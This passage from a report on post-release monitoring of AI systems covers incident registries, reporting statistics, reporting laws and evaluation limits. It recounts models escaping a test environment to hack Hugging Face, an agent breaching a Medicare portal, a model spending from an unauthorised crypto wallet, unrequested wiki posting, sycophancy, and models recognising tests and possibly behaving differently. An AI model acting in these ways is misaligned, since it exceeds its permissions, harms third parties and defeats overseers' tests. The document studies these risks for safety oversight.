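- the dates on which each site started and stopped using each version
- the full configuration behind the identifier
- the number of patients and conversations for each version
- outcomes for the same patients, such as hospital admissions and deaths

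The identifier has to change whenever any part of the configuration changes. If a registry had recorded only the model behind Claude Code in spring 2026, it would have missed all six changes. A deployer can generate the identifier automatically for the parts it controls by computing a hash, a short code that in practice changes whenever the file does. It can't hash the vendor's weights or safety filters, so the vendor would have to send its own identifier with each reply.

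Without version identifiers, a registry can hide a serious harm. Suppose the blood-pressure assistant's second version pushes patients towards too much medication, and twice as many of them go to hospital after a fall:

| | Patients | Admissions for falls | Per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 18,000 | 90 | 5.0 |
| Version 2 | 2,000 | 20 | 10.0 |
| Both under one name | 20,000 | 110 | 5.5 |

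Anyone who looks up the product by name sees the admission rate rise from 5.0 to 5.5, which could easily be chance. With separate records for each version, version 2 has 20 admissions when 10 were expected, and a count that high would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Collecting more data under the single name makes the problem clearer, but slowly. If 2,000 patients a month start on version 2 and nobody new starts on version 1, the combined rate reaches 7.5 nine months after the update, when each version has had 18,000 patients, and the vendor may have replaced version 2 by then.

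Clinics choose different update policies and vendors release versions gradually, so two versions are often in use at once. Analysts therefore need identifiers to tell which version was used for each patient. If every clinic switched on the same known day, analysts could instead compare patients who started before and after it.

### Where the comparison with hips breaks down

Registries don't randomise, so in the example version 2 might have gone first to clinics for older people, where 10 patients in 1,000 fall whichever version the clinic uses. The table would look the same even though version 2 was harmless. Analysts can adjust for age if the registry records it, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that registries collect limited data on such differences. If the clinics that update early also have more attentive staff, adjusting for age wouldn't correct for that.

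The remedy is to run randomised trials inside the registry. CRISTAL, which compared two drugs for preventing blood clots after joint surgery, followed more than 15,000 patients through the Australian registry for under A$1 million. Most large surgical trials cost more than A$5 million. A health service could test AI updates in a similar way, using a stepped-wedge trial, in which clinics receive the update in stages and in random order, and collecting outcomes through the registry. This would suit harms that appear within weeks, before the last clinics update.

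Privacy is a greater obstacle for AI registries than it was for hip implant registries. The Australian registry can include patients without asking for consent because the government has given it special legal status. A registry of AI assistants would have to link what people typed, or at least which version they used, to their medical records. A hospital could do this for its own patients, but it would be much harder for a consumer chatbot, whose developer may not know a user's real name. Removing names before data reach the registry protects patients but makes them harder to follow. In Assess-AI, only the hospital that submitted a record can trace it back to the patient, so the registry can't match it with a death certificate without that hospital's help.

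Frequent changes leave few patients per version. If a clinic's configuration changes daily and 100 patients use the assistant each day, a harm that affects 5 in 1,000 will produce one case every two days on average, and no single version will have enough patients to measure it. As in a platform trial, analysts would have to group minor changes. They should choose the groups before they see the outcomes, or they could keep regrouping until a large, safe group hid the results of a bad version.

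Some harms are never recorded as outcomes. Even the hip registry misses patients who live with a painful implant and never have it replaced. It now sends patients questionnaires, but only 50% to 70% completed them in the pilot. AI systems have many more failures of this kind. If a chatbot's flattery dissuades a man from seeking a second opinion and a doctor finds his cancer a year late, a registry might count the late diagnosis, but nothing in his medical record would link it to the chatbot. Free-text incident reports can describe such a case, but they usually don't include how often the system was used.

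A registry could fill part of this gap by treating the assistant's behaviour as an outcome. For each version, the deployer would draw a random sample of conversations, have reviewers use fixed instructions to grade them for flattery, invented facts or bad advice, and record the rates alongside hospital admissions and deaths.

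## Incident reports and pharmacovigilance methods

Trials of medicines miss rare harms. A trial with 3,000 patients on a new drug has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000, but only a 6% chance if it occurs in one in 50,000. Rare harms begin to appear after regulators approve the drug, when millions of people may take it, and pharmacovigilance is the work of finding them.

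Pharmacovigilance starts with spontaneous reports. A doctor, patient or manufacturer who suspects a side effect tells the regulator what the patient took and what happened, and doesn't have to prove that the drug caused it. Reports can therefore describe unexpected harms that a registry with a fixed list of outcomes would miss. But many people never report. *Artificial intelligence in vaccine development* lists delays, underreporting and inconsistent data among the weaknesses of VAERS, the US system for vaccine reports.

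Analysts next look for patterns in the reports and then check them in health records. In the United States, the FDA checks them with its Sentinel system, a network of insurers and health systems that each keep their own data and run the FDA's queries on it. Analysts can compare, for instance, how often people had a stroke after starting one drug with how often similar people did after starting another. Reports alone can't give those rates, because they don't include the people who took the drug and were fine.

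### The proportional reporting ratio

Regulators receive too many reports to find patterns by reading them, so they use statistics to decide which ones to investigate. One of the simplest is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports on one product that mention a given harm, and b is the number of other reports on that product. The letters c and d are the same counts for all the products in the comparison.

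Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports on the newest version of an AI assistant, and 30 of them describe someone who stopped a prescribed medicine on the assistant's advice. Of 4,000 reports on earlier versions, 40 describe the same thing. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 3% ÷ 1% = 3, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9 to 4.8. A common rule flags a product when the PRR is at least 2, the chi-squared statistic is at least 4, and at least three reports mention the harm. Here the chi-squared statistic is about 23, so the regulator would investigate.

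The PRR is easy to calculate because it doesn't require knowing how many people used the product, but this also makes it easy to misread. Suppose the 1,000 reports and the 4,000 reports each came from 2 million conversations. The newest version then has 15 reports of the harm per million conversations, compared with 20 for the earlier ones, but its PRR is 3 because people complain much less about everything else. So a developer could trigger a safety alarm by fixing dozens of minor annoyances.

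Press coverage can produce a false signal too. Suppose the newest version is no worse than its predecessors, and 10 of its 1,000 reports mention the harm. A newspaper then runs a story about a man who stopped taking his heart medicine, and readers who had similar experiences decide to report them. If the number of such reports doubles to 20, the total rises to 1,010, and the PRR is

(20 ÷ 1,010) ÷ (40 ÷ 4,000) ≈ 1.98.

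The ratio has nearly doubled although the model hasn't changed, and slightly more reports in response to the story would push it over the threshold. Publicity mainly affects the version in use at the time, because people filed most of the reports on earlier versions before the story appeared. If the story had doubled the reports on every version, the ratio would have stayed at 1. Analysts can check for this effect by recalculating the ratio without the reports filed after the story.

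Duplicates have a similar effect. If a patient, a doctor and the deployer each report the same 10 cases, the regulator has 30 reports out of 1,020 and a PRR of 2.9. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* describes vigiMatch, an algorithm that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed to find likely duplicates by comparing patients, drugs and events.

A real signal can also disappear. If 1,000 users complain that the newest version has a cold personality, the original 30 reports become 30 out of 2,000, and the PRR falls from 3 to 1.5.

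### From medicines to algorithms

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* recounts that Embi proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" in 2021 for the same kind of monitoring of algorithms in healthcare. The idea has since expanded to cover more than side effects. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, from November 2026, includes complaints, users' behaviour, disruption to staff routines and performance in subgroups. It recommends that hospitals decide before deployment what will trigger an alert and when to go back to an older version.

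Hospitals can also look for problems without waiting for reports. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, propose that hospitals set up units to monitor their algorithms with control charts, which factories have long used. A control chart plots a measure over time and raises an alarm when the measure leaves its normal range. The hard part is telling ordinary variation from a real change, such as a drop in a model's accuracy after a hospital adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, because the model was trained on patients treated under the old ones.

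One type of chart, the CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), adds up small excesses:

S = previous S + this week's count − expected count − allowance, or 0 if the result is negative

Suppose reviewers check 100 AI-drafted discharge letters a week and expect four to contain an important error. They set the CUSUM chart's allowance at one and its alarm at any S above 8. If they find 5, 3, 6, 7, 6, 8 and 7 errors over seven weeks, S goes 0, 0, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, and the alarm sounds in week seven. A chart that judged each week separately, with the usual limit of three standard deviations, would have sounded only if reviewers had found ten or more errors in a week. Lowering the CUSUM threshold would detect problems sooner but cause more false alarms.

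Seven weeks is fast by the standards of drug safety, but by then the developer may be close to releasing the next version. For outcomes such as deaths, the delay is much longer. Feng and colleagues note that hospitals can chart a model's inputs, such as patients' ages, straight away. This shows that the patients have changed, but not whether the predictions have become worse. Treatment can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm in the data, as when the warning leads a doctor to prevent an episode of low blood pressure.

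### AI devices in the FDA's reports

The FDA has collected reports on medical devices for decades, and its public database is called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. They usually have 30 days, or five if the problem needs urgent action to protect the public.

*Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that only 215 of the 5.1 million reports added to the database from 2015 to 2019 were about products that consist of software alone. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports to 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023.

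A few products account for most of these reports. The product codes for a system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor (275) make up 63% of the total. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but in their own table the top four product codes account for 82%. Most AI devices have few reports or none, which isn't evidence that they are safe. A remote monitoring platform had only two reports, and both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff. The makers with the most reports may be the most diligent about reporting, but nobody can tell without knowing how often people used each device.

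The reports are also incomplete. All 943 lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked its date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. For medical devices in general, about 22% of reports lacked the date and 13% lacked the occupation.

The categories fit AI poorly. Manufacturers had labelled 91% of the reports as malfunctions, 9% as injuries and two as deaths. Neither death report linked the device to the death. One "injury" involved a heart scan that wrongly came back clear, which the company traced to an analyst's mistake rather than to the software. Finer classifications don't help much. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted the FDA's reports using an international scheme with 27 main types of device problem, but one type covers every kind of software failure.

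Some AI failures can't show up in an individual report. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. This is not a malfunction, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives 100 patients the same estimate and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. No single doctor would see this, nor would a regulator who read the cases one by one, but a hospital could find it with a control chart.

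Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers also report every three months on any major changes to the training data or conditions of use. Regulators would then at least know that a device had changed, although a general-purpose model could be released and retired between two reports.

### Duties to report outside medicine

Outside medicine, the best-known collection of incident reports is the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms and near misses. Anyone can submit a case, and editors link it to news articles and other published accounts. The database held 1,361 incidents in March 2026, according to *A provider published its internal alignment-monitoring dashboard. Take the gift* (2026), from the newsletter EverythingThreads. It helps show what can go wrong, but its counts partly reflect which incidents journalists find interesting, because it depends on published accounts.

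Some developers are now legally required to report incidents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. For medical devices that already have their own reporting rules, the duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Developers of general-purpose models can follow a separate EU code of practice. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes the code's deadlines. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

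| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | Original start date was August 2, 2026; the EU has postponed its main high-risk rules to December 2027 or later |
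| EU code for general-purpose models | Serious cybersecurity breach; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 5 days for the breach; 15 for the harm | In use since August 2025; reports aren't public |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises such a risk | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | In force since January 1, 2026 |

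It is unclear how much Article 73 requires in practice before the postponed rules apply, because they include the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

The triggers have already proved too narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On September 18 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). New York and Illinois have also passed laws that cover incident reporting (American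 Enterprise Institute, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*).

The European categories also didn't cover a case in which OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. As The Next Web points out, this was neither clearly a security breach nor a measurable harm. It may still be the kind of event safety researchers most want to hear about, because it shows what agents do without being asked. A regulator could require reports of such behaviour before it causes harm, much as the FDA requires reports of malfunctions that have not yet hurt anyone. It would be hard to define the behaviour narrowly enough that serious reports aren't lost among trivial ones.

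### OpenAI's nineteen cases

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of its models misbehaving. By October 16, its disclosure page listed 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 19 happened in May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them months later.

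In one June case, an internal model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and spent money from it to complete a task. Both models' written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was allowed or ethical, but they went ahead. In the first case, the automated grader that scored the model's work didn't consistently flag the behaviour.

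These reports contain much more than a typical MAUDE entry, because OpenAI could read what the model did and the reasoning it wrote down. But 19 cases can't show how common such behaviour is. By September 26 OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned agent activity (TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so a rise in the number might mean that agents are behaving worse, that OpenAI is searching harder, or that it is disclosing more.

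### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

Documents tabled in Australia's parliament show where the time went in one case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | An internal OpenAI agent, researching medical spending, breaks into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme | 0 |
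| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old agent runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the government agency's public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the delay "utterly unacceptable" but the impact "relatively minor", since the agent had accessed only aggregated statistics, not individual records (Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026).

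A legal deadline would have removed only part of the delay. The EU code counts its deadline from when the company becomes aware of the incident. If a 15-day limit had applied from August 12, the agency would have heard by August 27, two weeks sooner but still 69 days after the breach. The longest part of the delay came before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done, and a deadline that starts at awareness gives a company no reason to look sooner. Regulators could also require developers to search their agents' logs within a fixed time. OpenAI says it now monitors all its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs for misalignment, according to Forlini.

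### Where the comparison with drugs is weakest

A drug report usually concerns a substance that other patients are still taking, whereas a report about "ChatGPT" may concern a configuration that existed for three days. Without a version identifier, nobody can connect that report with similar ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, argues that California will have to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. To allow comparisons between versions, that information would have to include the exact version and how much people had used it.

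Drug regulators can estimate exposure to a drug from sales and prescriptions. Chatbot developers know how many conversations each version has had, but outsiders rarely do, so they usually lack the denominator needed to calculate incident rates. Developers could easily fix this by giving regulators weekly conversation counts for each version.

People are less likely to report harm they don't notice. A patient with a rash knows that something is wrong, but the people who got the sycophantic model in the trial by Cheng and colleagues rated its answers more highly, so they had no reason to complain. A reporting system would probably receive more complaints about a chatbot that didn't flatter its users, so asking for more reports could make the comparison between versions more misleading.

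Even when someone reports a harm, it is difficult to show that the AI caused it. With a drug, investigators ask whether the symptom began after the first dose, stopped when the patient quit the drug and returned when they took it again. A known biological mechanism strengthens the case. No comparable mechanism links a model's weights to a user's decision to leave a job or stop taking a medicine. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* rightly objects that scientists still don't fully understand how some widely prescribed drugs work, but a drug's molecule stays the same while evidence about it accumulates over decades.

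Evidence about an AI version may come too late to act on. If a regulator reviews incident reports every three months, a version that lasts eight weeks can be replaced before the first review. The reports are still useful if the regulator turns what they show into a test for the next version. For example, if people stopped their medicines on the old version's advice, the developer can run the same conversations through the new version to see whether it gives the same advice.

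### Fast rollback and complete logs

The best argument for incident monitoring in AI is that developers can do two things that drug companies can't. The first is to withdraw a bad version from everyone quickly. OpenAI took about 24 hours to fully roll back its sycophantic GPT-4o update. When DePuy recalled its hip implant, 93,000 people already had one. A developer can therefore act on weaker evidence than a drug regulator needs, since a false alarm only leaves users with the old version for a few days.

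Developers can also keep a record of every conversation. A doctor who reports a side effect has to reconstruct what happened from memory and notes, whereas a developer can read the exchange. The developer can also run the same conversation through the same version of the model a hundred times. If the model gives the dangerous advice in 40 of those runs, the report was not a fluke. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find misbehaviour from the way users respond in real conversations, so a complaint made to the chatbot itself can serve as a report. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in old logs, although nobody had reported it.

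Logs and rollbacks both help, but they have limits. The logs of the Medicare breach existed from the first day, yet OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach. Logs contain what people typed but not what they did next, so they can show that a model told a man to stop taking his heart medicine but not that he had a heart attack. A rollback helps only if the older version is better, and the GPT-4o rollback returned users to a version that Sam Altman also considered too sycophantic. A rollback also can't undo what an agent has already done, such as copying files or spending someone's money.

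A hospital that rents its AI has neither advantage unless the contract provides it. It should ask the supplier to keep the previous version available for some weeks after each update and to record which version produced each reply. It should also name a staff member who can switch back without waiting for the supplier to agree there is a problem.

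## Rare, delayed and test-dependent behaviour

A hospital can switch back to an older version only after somebody notices that the new one is doing harm. Some harms escape notice under nearly every method described so far. They may be too rare to turn up in a study, appear after it has ended, or fall on people who weren't in it. A model may also behave worse in ordinary use than in tests, and then running more of the same tests won't reveal the problem.

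### Zero cases in three million conversations

Suppose a developer checks n conversations with a new version and finds no case of a particular harm. The true rate, p, could still be above zero. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

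This rearranges the earlier formula for a clinic's replay test, which statisticians call the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To rule out a rate above one per million with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 3 million clean conversations, and must start counting again with each version. One case raises the requirement to about 4.7 million conversations, and two cases raise it to about 6.3 million.

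A clinic with 1,000 conversations a day would need more than eight years to collect 3 million. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). If each user sent one message a week, OpenAI could collect 3 million messages in under 40 minutes.

OpenAI lacks a reliable way to recognise harmful conversations. If an automated grader misses half of them, the developer needs 6 million clean conversations, rather than 3 million, to establish the same bound. If the grader also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, people have to read about 3,000 false alarms for every 3 million conversations to find perhaps three real cases.

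### A doubling that a million users can't confirm

Comparing two versions is harder still. Suppose an A/B test gives each version to a million users, and a serious harm affects 10 people with the old version and 20 with the new one. Then

z = (20 − 10) ÷ √(20 + 10) ≈ 1.8

The z-score falls short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The 95% interval for the change runs from a slight fall to a fourfold rise, so the company can't tell whether the new version is worse. Even if the true rate has doubled from 10 to 20 per million, a test of this size has only about a 45% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2.4 million users per arm.

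If the company releases the version to 800 million people and the rate really has doubled, about 8,000 more of them will come to harm over a period as long as the test. A company could lower its threshold for harms this serious. With a one-sided threshold of 1.28, the test would detect the doubling about 71% of the time, but one in ten harmless versions would also trigger an alarm. That false alarm rate seems acceptable when the response is to hold back a release for a few days.

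### How many people a small percentage contains

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the shares of ChatGPT users who show signs of a mental health crisis, which are listed in the table. The third column applies these shares to 800 million users, and the last column applies them to one arm of the blood-pressure trial, as if its 2,300 patients resembled ChatGPT's users.

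| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | People | Expected in a trial arm of 2,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 1.6 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 3.5 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 3.5 |

A trial of ordinary size would include hardly any of the people for whom a bad answer is most dangerous, and many trials would exclude them on purpose.

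The figures describe the state people are in when they use ChatGPT. They don't show that ChatGPT caused it, since they include no comparison with similar people who don't use a chatbot. The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. OpenAI also warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods and users change, and that later figures may not be comparable, so a rise from one version to the next could come from a new definition.

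For safety, the more useful number would be how many of these people get a harmful reply. If one in 100 of those who show signs of suicidal planning did, that would be 12,000 people a week. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut inadequate replies about self-harm and suicide by 65%, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. The new model scored 91% on a set of test conversations, but OpenAI chose them because models tend to fail on them, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. Experts also disagree about what counts as a bad reply, and clinicians who graded the same answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

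### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate risks even when a test produces no harmful answers. An ordinary test runs each prompt once and records a pass or a fail, but a prompt that passes may still have a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on another attempt. The paper's method estimates this chance, called the "elicitation probability", for each prompt.

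They then look at how the worst prompt gets worse as the set of prompts grows. If p is the worst prompt's elicitation probability, −ln(p) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. The researchers fit this relationship to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend it to larger numbers. With invented figures:

| Number of prompts | −ln(p) for the worst prompt | Chance of a harmful answer |
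|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.25 | 29% |

A developer who tested only 1,000 prompts would probably see no failures. The forecast is that among 100,000 prompts, at least one is likely to cause a failure more than a quarter of the time. Small risks can also add up across many prompts. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

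Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

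A second experiment is closer to a deployer's situation. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast how likely the model was to choose a power-seeking or similar action in multiple-choice questions under the worst of those prompts. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The advantage was modest in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small sample had made the model favour the bad option. The error in those cases was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does when it can act freely.

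The method assumes that later prompts are more numerous but otherwise similar to the earlier ones. That is false if people who want dangerous information keep changing their approach until something works. The method also assumes that the trend continues. The tests covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the evaluation, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase. On the logarithmic scale that Jones and colleagues use, that is twice as far as anything they checked, so their claim that it requires "only slightly more extrapolation" seems optimistic.

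Even so, forecasts like these suit fast-changing models because they are easy to repeat. A deployer that rents a model and can't see its internal probabilities could run 1,000 prompts 100 times each on every new version. Those 100,000 replies are far fewer than the 3 million needed to rule out a rate of one case per million by counting. But the two methods estimate different things, and the forecast covers only behaviour that somebody has already thought to measure.

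### Dependence and lost skills

Some harms are common enough to detect but take time to develop. Kirk and colleagues ran a trial of warm and cold chatbot variants, and over four weeks people using the warm variants became more inclined to seek AI companionship. The trial was too short to show whether they saw less of their friends a year later.

Developers rarely have even four weeks before a release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of biological risks that began on October 26, 22 days before the model came out. That was enough time to find an immediate fault, which was that an early variant, with the surrounding filters switched off, rarely refused the requests in one benchmark. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. A four-week trial that began on October 26 would not have finished before the launch.

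Loss of skill can stay hidden even in a long trial, because it affects a doctor's patients in every arm. Suppose this happens in the blood-pressure trial. The percentages show how many patients have their blood pressure under control:

| Patients | At the start | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Trial doctors, with the assistant | 64% | 61% |
| Trial doctors, without the assistant | 60% | 57% |
| Doctors who have never used it | 60% | 60% |

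The trial shows a benefit of 4 points at both times. Compared with patients of doctors who have never used the assistant, however, patients treated with it are now only 1 point better off, and patients treated without it are 3 points worse off. To detect that 3-point loss, researchers would need about 4,200 patients per group if patients' outcomes were independent. With 100 patients per clinic, and outcomes within each clinic as similar as before, they would need about 12,600 per group, or 126 clinics with the assistant and 126 without.

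If doctors lose skills over a year of using an AI assistant, the loss can't be attributed to a single version. If the developer updates the assistant five times in that year, all five versions may have contributed, and going back to the first wouldn't restore the doctors' skills. Studies of delayed harm therefore have to cover the whole product line and include a comparison group that goes without it for years. Such a group is already hard to recruit for studies of coding tools, as METR found when developers refused to work without AI.

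### People who never used the system

As with the Airbnb listings, a trial can overstate a benefit when one person's gain is another's loss. Suppose 200 pupils in a region apply for 100 college places, and researchers give a random half of them an AI tool that improves their applications. Sixty of the 100 pupils with the tool get a place, compared with 40 of the 100 without it, so the researchers measure a gain of 20 percentage points.

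If no pupils had the tool, 50 of every 100 would have got in. The figure would also be 50 if every pupil had it, because the number of places is fixed. Half of the reported 20-point gain comes from pupils in the comparison group losing places. Adding more pupils to the trial would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal this.

Researchers can measure a tool's harm to people who never use it by randomising regions as well as people. Some regions get no tool, some give it to half of their pupils, and some give it to all of them. The harm is the difference between pupils without the tool in regions where half have it (40%) and pupils in regions where nobody does (50%). The design works for harms that stay within a region, but it can't isolate harms that spread everywhere at once, such as false information posted online.

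### When a model recognises the test

The problems described so far come from having too few people, too little time or the wrong comparison group. Evaluation awareness can make the measurements themselves unrepresentative.

Evaluation awareness has become more common in OpenAI's recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original sessions, which came from several models, was 0.76%. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as cited in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

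How often a model recognises that it is being tested depends heavily on the test. Apollo Research found this evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also often recognised tests.

Recognising a test does no harm to the result unless the model then behaves differently. If it does, the measured rate of misbehaviour is a mixture:

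measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

where a is the share of tests that the model recognises. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations that it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of the tests, the measured rate is 0.6%. More data makes this worse in one respect:

| Number of tests | Measured rate | 95% interval | Includes the true 1%? |
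|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.1% to 1.1% | Yes |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 0.55% to 0.65% | No |

Running more tests reduces the random error but not the bias, so the developer becomes more certain of a wrong number. The bias also distorts comparisons between versions. If the next version recognises 60% of the tests and is otherwise the same, its measured rate falls by a third, to 0.4%, even though users get just as much dangerous advice.

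A developer can't correct for this by adding a safety margin, because the bias can go either way. OpenAI notes that a model may also act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment, which would make the test overstate the danger. The company suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored much like contaminated tests, which the model saw during training.

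Excluding tasks where a model shows signs of knowing it is being tested helps a little. In the coding replay, GPT-6 Astra had 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model showed such signs, the reduction was about 57%, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from the tests that GPT-6 Astra visibly recognised. But this check can exclude only cases where the awareness appears in a model's written reasoning, and according to the same system card, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information.

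GPT-6.2 Astra's results on most alignment tests were similar to GPT-6 Astra's. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading over time. He may be right, but the scores would also be similar if the newer model behaved as well as the older one.

A perfect score is just as hard to interpret. In one cybersecurity test, OpenAI planted a service that the model was not allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra would respect every limit in real use. The rule of three can't show this either, because its bound applies only to conditions like those of the test.

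Developers can estimate how much testing changes a model's behaviour by grading test and live conversations in the same way and comparing how often a behaviour occurs in each. The users and tasks must be similar, and the behaviour must be common enough to count in live use. Neither replaying past conversations nor running ordinary benchmarks would detect a serious act that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and only when the model believes nobody is testing it.

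### How each kind of evidence copes

The ratings in this table are judgements. They assume a well-run study or system that records which version each person used. "Unanticipated" harm means harm nobody had thought to look for.

| Evidence | Rare | Delayed | Collective | Test-dependent | Unanticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional trial | Poor: too few participants | Partial: follow-up can last years, but the version may be gone | Poor, unless researchers randomise whole clinics or regions | Good if people use the system in ordinary life or work | Partial: staff may notice harms outside the planned outcomes |
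| Platform trial | Poor: each version's arm is small | Partial: patients can stay in follow-up after their arm closes | Poor: doctors carry habits between arms | Good, for the same reason as a conventional trial | Partial: trialists can add an outcome later, but will have missed earlier cases |
| Evidence carried between versions | Poor: old trials contain few rare events | Partial: older versions have longer follow-up, which may not apply to the new one | Poor: the old trial's blind spots remain | Poor if the link between versions rests on test scores | Poor: a new fault has no counterpart in the old data |
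| A/B test | Partial: even a million users per arm can miss a doubling | Poor: most tests last two weeks or less | Poor: logs omit people who aren't users | Good: the conversations are real | Poor: the sycophantic GPT-4o update passed because nobody measured sycophancy |
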